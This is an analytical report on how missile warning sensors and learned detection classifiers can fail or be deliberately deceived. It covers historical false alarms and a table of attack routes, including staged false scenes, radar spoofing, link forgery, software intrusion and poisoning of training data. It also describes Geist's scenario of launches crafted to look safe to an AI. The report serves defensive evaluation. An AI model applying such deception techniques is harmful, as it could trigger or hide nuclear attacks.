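# Safety standards, security standards and the deliberate deception of missile warning sensors

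## How missile warning works and how it goes wrong

Missile warning systems detect missile launches and report them to commanders. The United States and Russia built national systems during the Cold War and still run them, using satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and a submarine-launched one can take much less. A warning system therefore has only minutes to produce an assessment, and national leaders might rely partly on that assessment when deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons.

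A missile warning system can give a wrong answer because a part broke or because somebody made a mistake in designing or operating it. Safety standards such as DO-178C (for aircraft software) and IEC 61508 (for electronic safety systems in general) address these causes. An opponent can also cause a wrong answer deliberately. Security standards such as DO-326A and IEC 62443 address opponents who get into a system, but an opponent can also stay outside and present a false scene or signal to sensors that are working correctly. Showing that a given system resists this kind of deception is a separate task, and a harder one when the detection software learned its decision rule from data.

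### How the sensors work

A burning rocket motor leaves a plume of very hot gas, much of it water vapour and carbon dioxide. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains why a satellite can detect it. The hot gases radiate most strongly in a few narrow infrared bands. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight in those bands, so the plume looks bright against a dark Earth to a sensor with the right filter. The atmosphere also hides the missile until it has climbed out of the lower layers, so designers who choose these bands give up detection in roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

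Soviet designers put their Oko satellites in long elliptical orbits from which the US missile fields lay near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would soon stand out against black space instead of sunlit cloud. The American Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites looked down on the whole hemisphere from geostationary orbit. Each one swept a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across its view every ten seconds and removed most of the slowly changing background on board, then sent about half a percent of the data to the ground. The Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Its current infrared satellites include the newer Space-Based Infrared System, and it runs five Upgraded Early Warning Radars on the ground, according to *Missile Defense System*, the fiscal 2025 assessment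 by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E).

Radars instead send out radio pulses and use the echoes to track solid objects, whether or not they are hot. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a run of false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), satellites detect a launch first, coastal radars pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that.

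The military name for requiring both is dual phenomenology. Two sensors that respond to different physical effects must agree before commanders treat a warning as confirmed. The senators called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may resemble a plume, but a radar would find no solid body to track. An old rocket stage falling out of orbit may look like a warhead to a radar, but it has no burning motor. If each sensor gave a false report in one case out of a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would err together in one case out of a million. But an opponent who plans for both sensors will try to make them fail together, and the calculation doesn't hold if their errors are linked. The rule also delays confirmation, because the radar detects the missile minutes after the satellite does.

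### Two errors and one threshold

The raw measurements contain no yes or no. Software turns them into a score, *s*, for how closely the event resembles a missile, and reports a missile when the score passes a fixed value, the detection threshold *t*. Two errors are possible. A false alarm is a report of a missile when there is none. A missed detection is no report, or a late one, when there is a missile. In symbols:

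- chance of a false alarm = P(*s* > *t*, given no missile)
- chance of a missed detection = P(*s* ≤ *t*, given a missile)

Raising *t* makes the first number smaller and the second larger. Waiting for a few more sweeps before deciding involves a similar trade-off, since it filters out brief glints but delays true reports. Only better sensors, or software that better distinguishes missiles from everything else, can reduce both errors together.

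False alarms are hard to suppress because a warning system scans very often and attacks almost never happen. A satellite that sweeps every ten seconds makes about 3.15 million sweeps a year. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of a false report on each sweep, it would produce about three false reports a year, which is a lot when each could be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

The US system of 1979 and 1980 handled this by keeping the sensors sensitive and relying on people to sort the detections. Its computers compared each infrared event with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches, and duty officers at four command posts discussed whatever came through in a conference call known as a "missile display conference". Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, all of which followed either a real physical event or a change in how the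 sensors were set up. Another 147 conferences over the same eighteen months, about 4 percent of the total, dealt with possible threats to North America. Officers escalated to the next level, a threat assessment conference, four times, though there was no attack.

There is much less public evidence on missed detections, since a miss in peacetime seldom attracts attention. Most of it is analysis of coverage. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual missiles. Two years earlier, Forden and colleagues had identified corridors in the Atlantic and Pacific from which submarine-launched missiles could reach Russia without crossing a working radar's field of view. These findings are historical and specific to Russia, so they should not be treated as a current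 miss rate for any country.

### Learned detectors, fielded and planned

A learned detector is detection software that gets its decision rule from data, by machine learning, instead of from an engineer. Developers gather recorded or simulated events, each labeled with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the software's internal numbers until its scores separate missiles from other things as well as it can. The software then compares each new event's score with a threshold, as before. An engineer can usually read a handwritten rule and see what would satisfy it, while a learned rule may consist of millions of numbers that mean little individually.

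Public sources from 2025 and 2026 do not establish that any country uses a learned detector in operational missile warning. The closest candidates are two US upgrades:

- FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system, processes data from infrared satellites, and its managers want it to match satellite detections with radar tracks. Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, reports that the service has accepted part of it for use in regional missile warning and technical intelligence, and plans to have it supporting the round-the-clock strategic warning mission by early 2027. She describes the software at some length without mentioning machine learning.
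- The early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska, received an "Advanced Object Classification" upgrade, which the Space Force tested with models and simulations in April and May 2025. DOT&E does not explain how the classification works, and the name would suit a handwritten method just as well.

This silence is weak evidence in either direction, because the detailed assessments are classified.

The plans are more explicit. In September 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was seeking AI to cut through the confusion of missile defense. This was a solicitation, so it doesn't establish that the department already has such a system. In *From Earth to Orbit*, Lockheed Martin writes that its Next Generation Interceptor "aims to adopt continuous-learning capabilities", with guidance that improves as it takes in flight and sensor data.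 This is also a future feature, and it belongs to an interceptor rather than a warning sensor. The company also describes language models that help its engineers write and test flight software, but that use puts no learned component into the finished detector.

So the question of whether a learned detector resists deception is, on the public evidence, one to settle before fielding.

### Three causes of a wrong report

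A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because something physical has degraded, and engineers can assign it a rate, such as a number of failures per million hours. A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Deception means making a sensor system report something false by controlling what it observes or receives. Unlike the other two causes, deception requires a person who wants the error to happen.

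Four well-known incidents show how the first two causes work in practice, and most popular retellings get at least one of them partly wrong.

Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Investigators traced the false counts to a faulty integrated circuit in a communications device at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that analyses warning data. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the missile counts would go. The circuit was turning some of the zeros into twos. It did so again on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault.

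This is the only one of the four incidents with a random hardware failure at its root, but it also had systematic causes. The US government's audit office (GAO) blamed "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages" in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD also had no display showing what it was sending to the other posts. Without these systematic failures, a bad chip would probably have been only a maintenance problem. There is also some doubt about the chip. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again under test, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Podvig (2023) points out in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that stray twos do not explain every number on the screens: one command post showed six missiles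 on 6 June, and another had shown 9,000 on 28 May.

On 9 November 1979, displays at US command posts showed a mass Soviet attack that was not happening. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output reached the live warning display by a route that nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later admitted that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". Forden and colleagues give the more common account, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. GAO attributed the event to test data that staff had inadvertently fed into the live computers, and reported that the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

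Systematic failure is the right label because of the practice of testing on the live system, although no one ever demonstrated the exact mechanism. The Soviet Union had made much the same mistake the year before. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a radar commander in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters while showing the system to a visiting party official in January 1978. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff.

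Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no malfunction. The satellite picture available to the crew did not show the launches. Petrov reported a false alarm. A high-level commission reportedly concluded that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, the satellite and the US missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellite's grazing view was meant to prevent that kind of error.

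This was also a systematic failure, because the design could not cope with a rare but natural scene. The common claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war looks overstated. Podvig finds no sign that higher command centres were preparing to act on the alarm, and notes that Soviet procedure relied on confirmation, typically from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before a launch order.

**January 1995, the Norwegian rocket.** On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its speed, altitude and discarded parts resembled those of an American Trident missile, and Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at that pattern. The radar measured the rocket correctly, but the operators did not know it was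 harmless. Norway had given notice of the launch, and the US European Command (EUCOM) says thirty countries, including Russia, were notified. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar crew, which would make this a systematic failure of operation combined with a radar that could not distinguish a Black Brant from a Trident.

EUCOM's account also repeats the report that President Yeltsin activated his "nuclear keys" during the alert. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. Russia's satellites were monitoring the US land-based missile fields and detected no launches, so the second kind of sensor probably did help, although it could not rule out an attack from submarines.

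### What the accidents leave out

None of the four incidents was a deliberate deception, so they cannot be used to estimate how often deception occurs, and they are not evidence that warning systems resist it. The lack of recorded deceptions is unsurprising. A country that can fool an opponent's warning system has good reason to save that ability for a war, and a deception that hides a missile leaves no alarm for a commission to investigate.

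The incidents of 1983 and 1995 were similar in mechanism to deliberate deception. In both, as far as anyone has established, the equipment worked as designed but produced a false report because something outside it looked like a missile. That likeness to a missile was accidental, whereas an opponent would create it on purpose and could keep adjusting it until the system was fooled.

In June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts rejected the data because the sensors themselves showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would follow, and different posts were seeing different things. Petrov had similar grounds for doubt, since a handful of missiles made no sense as an American first strike. These are all signs of a clumsy error. A competent deceiver would try to supply a plausible number of missiles in a sensible order and show everyone the same picture.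 Podvig raises a related worry about software in a 2023 article. Officers in 1980 gave considerable weight to a screen of random numbers even though direct sensor data contradicted it, and he asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system if the people at NORAD could not explain it either.

The senators themselves came closest to asking about deception. They thought the duty officers had dealt well with erroneous data, but raised and left open the question of whether the same officers could have handled a real attack "preceded by stray and erroneous data introduced into the system".

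## Stating the claim and listing the ways to deceive the system

The claim "this detector resists deception" can't be tested because it doesn't specify which wrong answers count, how often they may happen or how capable the opponent is. The evaluator first needs to write the claim in a form that a test could contradict, and then list what an opponent could do to make it false.

The detector used as an example here is invented, but it follows the general pattern of US missile warning. A satellite takes an infrared picture, or frame, of a large region every few seconds. A learned classifier on the ground follows each bright event through a run of frames and scores how closely it resembles a missile plume. When the score passes a threshold, duty officers get an unconfirmed alarm. The alarm becomes confirmed when a radar tracks a solid object on a matching path. A radar track with no matching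 infrared alarm also counts as an unconfirmed alarm.

### What an opponent might want

The most obvious aim is to cause a false alarm. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, calls an attack "enabling" if it helps bring about a launch or explosion, for instance by spoofing an early-warning system into reporting an attack. He calls an attack that stops systems from working "disabling".

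A deliberate false alarm may have deceived Syrian air defences in April 2018. A few days after American, British and French strikes on the country, they fired several missiles at an attack that wasn't happening, according to DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018). *False alarm set off Syrian air defences* (2018), a Reuters story published by Egypt Today, quotes an anonymous commander on the government's side who blamed "a joint electronic attack" by Israel and the United States on Syrian radar. The Pentagon said it had no activity in the area, and Israel declined to comment. Nervous crews could have made the same mistake on their own, so the accusation remains unproven.

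An opponent might instead want to hide a real launch, or delay its detection until the warning is useless. The best-known reported case again involves Syrian air defence. In 2007, Israeli jets with no stealth features bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria without Syrian radars detecting them. Futter cites reports that a program called Suter had broken into the air-defence network and let the attackers control what the sensors could detect, though it is still unclear how it worked.

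A less obvious aim is to produce so many doubtful alarms that operators stop believing them. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley's *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018) warns that officers will hesitate to declare an emergency if they have experienced false alarms before, and that the enemy may have caused those alarms deliberately. It cites Pearl Harbor, where a radar crew detected the Japanese aircraft 137 miles out and headquarters told the crew the planes were friendly. Headquarters made this mistake without being deceived, because it had a harmless explanation ready, and a history of false alarms would give a modern watch officer another one. None of these alarms has to survive a radar check, so this is probably the easiest aim to achieve, and it makes a real attack easier to hide later.

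Radar confirmation makes it harder to create a false alarm, because the opponent has to fool both sensors, but it also lets the opponent keep a real attack unconfirmed by fooling only one. Requiring both sensors also leaves more launches unconfirmed when nobody interferes. If each sensor independently detects 95 percent of launches, both detect only about 90 percent (0.95 × 0.95). Nuño and Standley describe the same problem in the satellite system that detects nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome".

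With the aims separated, the developers of the example detector could make a claim like this one:

The opponent has a national missile programme, knows the satellite's orbit and the infrared bands it uses, and can train a similar classifier to practise on. The opponent has no access to the ground station, the data links or the training data. Against this opponent, the detector raises an alarm within 60 seconds of a missile clearing the clouds in at least 99 launches out of 100, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts at a false alarm reach radar confirmation, and officers receive no more than two false unconfirmed alarms a month.

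The numbers are invented, but each one corresponds to a different aim, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The sentence about access needs as much scrutiny as the numbers because it excludes several kinds of attack from the claim. The evaluator should ask what evidence shows that the opponent lacks that access.

### Five routes to a wrong report

An opponent can interfere at any point from the scene in front of the sensor to the data used to train the classifier. None of the public sources reviewed gives the cost of these methods, so any ranking by cost is a rough judgement based on what each one requires.

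The opponent can change the scene itself, by showing the sensor something that resembles a missile or by making a missile resemble something else. The opponent needs a place within the sensor's view, which may be on its own territory, and some knowledge of what raises and lowers the classifier's score, but doesn't need access to the system. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, points out that attackers can craft misleading inputs for a learned system without having access to it, so protecting the software doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Geist and Lohn also expected such attacks to be harder in nuclear matters than in the laboratory. Someone attacking an image classifier can alter any pixel, while a government trying to mislead a warning system might have to move real forces in a particular pattern. A decoy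 that matches a plume in a single frame could be fairly cheap, but one that also climbs and accelerates like a missile over many frames would have to be nearly a missile itself.

An attacker can also send a signal straight at the sensor, which requires a transmitter or light source with a line of sight to it. Jamming overwhelms a radar with noise, while spoofing sends it forged echoes of objects that aren't there. A bright enough light can dazzle an infrared sensor. A jammer needs to know little more than the frequencies in use, but jamming tends to be noticed because officers can usually tell when a radar has stopped working properly. Forging a convincing echo requires better equipment and much more knowledge of how the radar works.

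Data can also change on its way from the sensor to the people who use it. A few wrong digits can be enough to cause a false alarm, as in June 1980. To do this on purpose, an opponent needs access to the link, knowledge of the message format and a way past any encryption and authentication, so the difficulty depends mostly on how good those protections are. The University of York's *General guidance* describes the equivalent attack on an automated vehicle. False data sent to the part that sets its speed could make it hit obstacles that its sensors had detected or brake in the middle of a junction. An opponent with the same access to a warning system could therefore cause either a missed detection or a false alarm.

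A more ambitious method is to break into the software, where an intruder could move the detection threshold, alter the classifier or change what the officers' screens show. Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018) lists human error, design flaws and suppliers among the ways in. Keeping a system off the internet helps but does not guarantee its security. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, and Futter reports that it probably arrived on a USB drive carried by an unwitting employee. Its makers first had to map the plant's systems in detail, which suggests that such an attack takes considerable knowledge and money. Old equipment also offers some protection. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2013 that much of the nuclear command system was old and hard-wired from point to point, which made it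 difficult for outsiders to reach. Modern replacements may be easier to reach.

An opponent can also act years earlier by poisoning the data the classifier learns from. Geist and Lohn write that an insider or a hacker could replace data, someone could plant wrong examples in openly available collections, or the adversary could behave in ways that set a false precedent. False precedents are a particular problem for missile warning, because many of the recorded launches available for training are likely to be the opponent's own tests. An opponent who never tests a missile the way it would fly in war leaves a gap in the data without needing access to any computer system. There has never been a nuclear exchange to supply the missing data, so developers have to rely on simulations and exercises. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists poor training data and adversary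 action as separate technical risks, but here the adversary can cause the poor data.

Applied to the example detector, the routes look like this:

| Route | What the opponent does | Access | Knowledge | Cost | Does radar confirmation help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False or altered scene | Imitates a plume, or disguises a real one | A place in the satellite's view | What drives the classifier's score | Medium to high | Yes, against heat sources with no solid body; it may also catch a disguised launch minutes later |
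| Forged or jammed signal | Dazzles the satellite, or jams or spoofs the radar | Line of sight to the sensor | Little for jamming, a lot for spoofing | Medium for jamming, high for spoofing | Less, because the radar may be the target |
| Forged data on a link | Alters frames or alarm messages on the way | The link | Message format and a way past encryption | High if the protections are sound | Yes, unless radar data uses the same link |
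| Intrusion into the software | Changes the threshold or the classifier | Network, insider or supplier | A detailed map of the system | Very high | Yes, unless the same software handles radar data |
| Poisoned training data | Stages misleading tests, or tampers with stored examples | None for staged tests | How developers collect and label data | Low to high, with years of patience | Yes, if the radar's software doesn't share the flaw |

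Much of the protection a second sensor provides depends on keeping its data separate from the first sensor's. If one program combines the two sets of data, an intruder in that program can make them agree. DO-326A and IEC 62443 mainly address the links and the software, so an evaluator needs other evidence about the scene and the signal.

### Putting attacks into the safety argument

The list of routes does little good in a security file that the safety engineers never read. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) proposed including attacks in the safety case itself. A safety case is a structured argument that a system meets its safety requirements, made up of claims, evidence, and arguments connecting the two. Safety cases are already used in the railway, offshore oil and nuclear industries and for military systems.

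Engineers using their method go through an existing case claim by claim and ask how an attacker would affect each one. The hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise how likely a hazard is to end in an accident, because someone may now want an accident to happen. They then look for security controls that could support the weakened claims, check how those controls affect the design, and repeat the process.

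Bloomfield and colleagues tried this on an outline case for a small device such as a smart sensor or a medical pump. Much of the case had to change. Several of the changes carry over to the example detector:

- The top claim needs an explicit description of the attackers and their resources, which ordinary safety cases often leave implicit.
- The claim that the device will keep working has to allow for attackers who improve. A detector that resists deception this year may be easy to fool in five, even if nothing in it has changed.
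- Somebody has to show that the delivered device matches the one that evaluators examined, since an attacker could tamper with it in between. Retraining a learned detector raises the same question, because new data can produce a decision rule that nobody has evaluated.
- Confidentiality becomes a safety matter. If the classifier leaked, an opponent could practise on the real thing instead of a substitute.
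- The evidence itself becomes a target. A compromised testing tool could deliberately leave out what it found.

The method gives outside deception a place in the argument, but it doesn't supply the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrated it with security controls from a US government catalogue, including account management, access restrictions and configuration settings. None of these would stop an opponent from staging a false scene. Their case was also a sketch for a generic device. Twelve years later, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) still found "little guidance" on how to structure a combined safety and security argument, and offered a framework for one.

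### Whether an attack can have a probability

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, argues that probability is the wrong concept for attacks. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail on its own, but whether somebody attacks it depends on motive, skill and opportunity, which can change overnight while the engineering stays the same. As an example, Ladkin asks what the "probability" is that an attacker has just argued with a lover and wants to do damage somewhere.

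The proposed alternative records how few barriers are left. At level 1, nobody knows of the vulnerability. At level 2, somebody knows of it but has no way to exploit it, and at level 3, a working method exists. At level 4, there is also a way to get that method into the system, and at level 5, it is installed and only has to run. The evaluator then combines the level with the severity of the harm.

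Deception from outside has fewer barriers. Ladkin calls it external malaction, in which the attacker exploits what the system exposes to its surroundings and the system responds exactly as its designers specified. The attacker doesn't have to get anything inside the system, so level 3 is already the top. An opponent who has worked out a false scene that would deceive the example detector only has to stage it.

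The objection is convincing against a claim such as "deception will succeed less than once in 10,000 years", which depends on how often people will try. It is less convincing against the example detector's claim, whose figures for hidden launches and confirmed false alarms give the chance of an error when an opponent with stated resources does try. Testers can estimate that chance by attempting the deception themselves, but only for the methods they think of. Geist and Lohn note that simulated adversaries are fully effective only if the tester can envision every attack, which they call an "impossibly tall order" that all military systems face anyway. Ladkin's levels have a practical drawback because they don't help a manager with a limited budget choose between two methods that both exist and would both do the worst possible harm.

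### Who would gain from deceiving a nuclear warning system

A nuclear-armed state has a strong reason not to fake an attack that appears to come from itself, because the other side may respond by firing real missiles at it. Futter therefore expects the United States or Russia to try to stop each other's nuclear command systems from working, and sees third parties such as terrorist groups as the ones who might try to worsen a crisis or cause a launch. A third party could also make its interference look like someone else's.

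This argument is valid but limited, and it doesn't justify dropping false alarms from the tests. Unconfirmed alarms in peacetime carry much less danger of retaliation, so a state could still use them to wear down trust. Terrorist groups seldom have rockets or large transmitters, so they are more likely to attack the links and the software.

A state has a clearer reason to hide an attack. Geist and Lohn imagined an adversary convinced that it had found a pattern of launches and trajectories that an AI system would classify as safe while the missiles were on their way. Even if the adversary were wrong, it could start a war because of this belief, and its target would have failed to deter the attack despite having a detector that worked perfectly.

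Geist has since argued more broadly that AI may help those who hide at least as much as those who look for them, whereas many analysts expect better sensors and AI to leave even mobile missiles and submarines unable to hide. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that the hider has better data. A country knows its own forces, can model how they look to a sensor and can test deceptions on the model. The other side has to learn from noisy observations, some of which the hider may have faked. They foresee "fog of war machines", automated planners that would arrange decoys, fake signals and real equipment to confuse an observer. The result wouldn't have to resemble any particular target, since a scene that makes no sense to software or analysts could hide things just as well.

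Adding more sensors may not solve the problem, for two reasons given in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, anyone using unreliable data needs a theory of which data to discount, and more data of equally doubtful quality can't provide one. Second, many different situations can fit the same observations, and each added source makes it more work to find the right one, with the demand growing faster than computing power. Lin adds that this computational result holds for the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer may be good enough if its assumptions hold. But a deceiver will look for the cases and assumptions that make the software fail, so these qualifications are less reassuring for deliberate deception than for natural sources of error.

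Geist's argument applies only partly to missile warning. It mostly concerns finding launchers and submarines before they fire, and a missile in flight is much harder to hide than a parked truck. The argument applies better to false and confusing scenes, because a country's knowledge of its own missiles also helps it to imitate them. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI as already in use to create "ghost" radar and thermal signatures. Fooling one battlefield sensor is still much easier than fooling a satellite over many frames and then a radar. Geist and Lohn thought AI could also help observers by making early warning more reliable, which would reduce the danger of a response to a phantom attack.

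The strategic effects also differ. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks deception may help nuclear deterrence to hold because it makes a disarming first strike less likely to succeed. Confusion about where the other side keeps its missiles may well be stabilising, but confusion about whether they are already in the air is more dangerous, especially for a government that fears losing its own forces if it waits. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states to be less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. Such a state could also more safely wait for confirmation, which would make a false alarm less useful to whoever caused it.

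## What DO-178C and IEC 61508 evidence proves

A supplier might offer an IEC 61508 certificate or a record of compliance with DO-178C to show that a missile warning detector is dependable. Both standards come from other fields, but a military customer can ask for either in a contract. The evidence is useful because it shows that the supplier has dealt with broken parts and design mistakes in a disciplined way. However, neither standard requires testing the detector against someone who is trying to fool it.

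### Failure rates for hardware

Engineers who use IEC 61508 start with a hazard, such as a reactor that could overheat. They design a safety function to deal with it, for instance a system that measures the temperature and cuts off the chemical supply. They then decide how dependable the function must be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding.

Each IEC 61508 safety integrity level has two failure bands. If the safety function has to act no more than once a year, engineers use the band for the average chance that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, or continuously, they use the band for the number of dangerous failures per hour.

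| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ because those are the lowest values designers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the first part of the standard's next edition.

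Missile warning needs both columns. Attacks are rare, so the first column suits missed detections, and at SIL 4 the system would miss fewer than one attack in 10,000. False alarms can happen at any hour, so the second column suits them, and at SIL 4 there would be fewer than one in about 11,000 years. In a chemical plant, a false alarm usually causes an unnecessary shutdown, and engineers count the failure behind it as safe. A warning system has no equivalent safe failure, because it could miss an attack or raise a false alarm that helps to start a war. The evaluator should check that the supplier counted the failures behind both missed detections and false alarms as dangerous.

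These figures cover only random hardware failures, the kind that physical degradation causes, although they look like guarantees about the whole detector. To calculate them, engineers look up or estimate a failure rate for each component and add up the rates of the dangerous failures.

They also give credit for self-tests that run automatically while the system operates. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests find:

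diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Suppose the ground computer of the example detector has two dangerous failures per million hours, and technicians test it fully once a year. A failure that nobody notices lasts about half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. With no self-tests, the chance that the computer is broken when a missile appears is about 0.009 (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,380), which is in the SIL 2 band. If self-tests find 90 percent of the failures and technicians repair those quickly, the chance drops to about 0.0009, in the SIL 3 band. IEC's 2010 guidelines on applying the standard include tables of such results for full tests at intervals from six months to ten years. The standard also limits the level that developers can claim for a system without spare channels, so this calculation is not enough to establish the level.

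Self-tests of this kind address a weakness in missile warning. Routinely comparing the missile count sent with the count calculated would probably have caught NORAD's faulty circuit in June 1980.

### Methods for design mistakes

The missing comparison was a systematic failure, meaning one that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents can remove. Replacing the part doesn't help, because the new part has the same mistake, and neither does adding a spare computer that runs the same software. All software failures are systematic, since software does not wear out.

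The standard deals with these failures by listing techniques for specifying, designing and testing a system. Its tables grade each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or with no recommendation for or against. Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify what software must do and to check it, have no recommendation at SIL 1, are recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and are highly recommended at SIL 4. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique must explain why. The 2010 tables also list using artificial intelligence to correct faults as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. That entry concerns software that repairs a running system, so it does not settle whether a learned detector can comply.

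A developer who has followed all of this can claim the SIL for the whole function, including its software. IEC's draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it allows developers who meet every requirement to treat the target failure measure as achieved. The label "SIL 3 software" therefore rests on a judgement, drawn from industrial experience, that careful methods are good enough for that level, rather than on a measured failure rate of one in a thousand.

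Software with a long working history is a partial exception. IEC's 2010 overview of techniques includes an annex on estimating the dependability of such software statistically. If a program has handled *n* independent demands without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance of failing on any one demand is below about 3/*n*, so 30,000 correct responses would support a figure of one in 10,000. The estimate holds only if future demands resemble past ones. No missile warning system has a history of 30,000 attacks, and an opponent would have good reason to make the next attack look different.

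### Software levels in DO-178C

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, assigns software a level from A to E according to the harm its failure could contribute to. Developers determine the level through a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. For large aircraft in the United States, the guidance for that assessment is the Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity and sets a maximum probability for most of them. The class of the worst failure condition determines the software's level.

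| Worst failure condition | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Structural coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition, decision and statement |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 | Every decision and statement |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
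| Minor | about 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D | 26 | 2 | None |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is something the developers have to show, for example that the source code complies with the design. The number of objectives rises most from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developers mainly show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, while at Level C they must also verify the detailed design and the code. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but it requires someone other than the author to check many more of the results.

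A missile warning detector would be Level A on this scale, because a false warning of nuclear attack could contribute to many deaths. But the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities", so an airliner crash and a nuclear war would both be Level A.

Most of the evidence about the finished program comes from testing. Requirements-based tests check that the software meets its written requirements. If the example detector is required to raise an alarm only after an event has stayed above the threshold for five frames, testers feed in events that last four, five and six frames. Robustness tests check that the software copes with abnormal inputs and conditions, such as a missing frame, a brightness value outside the permitted range or a calculation that takes too long.

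Structural coverage measures how much of the code these tests exercised. Suppose a line of code raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold and the event has lasted at least five frames. A single test that raises the alarm can execute every statement. To cover the decision, testers need a second test in which the alarm stays off. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests here: one with both conditions true, one with only the score too low, and one with only the duration too short. Gaps in coverage reveal untested code, and sometimes code that no requirement called for.

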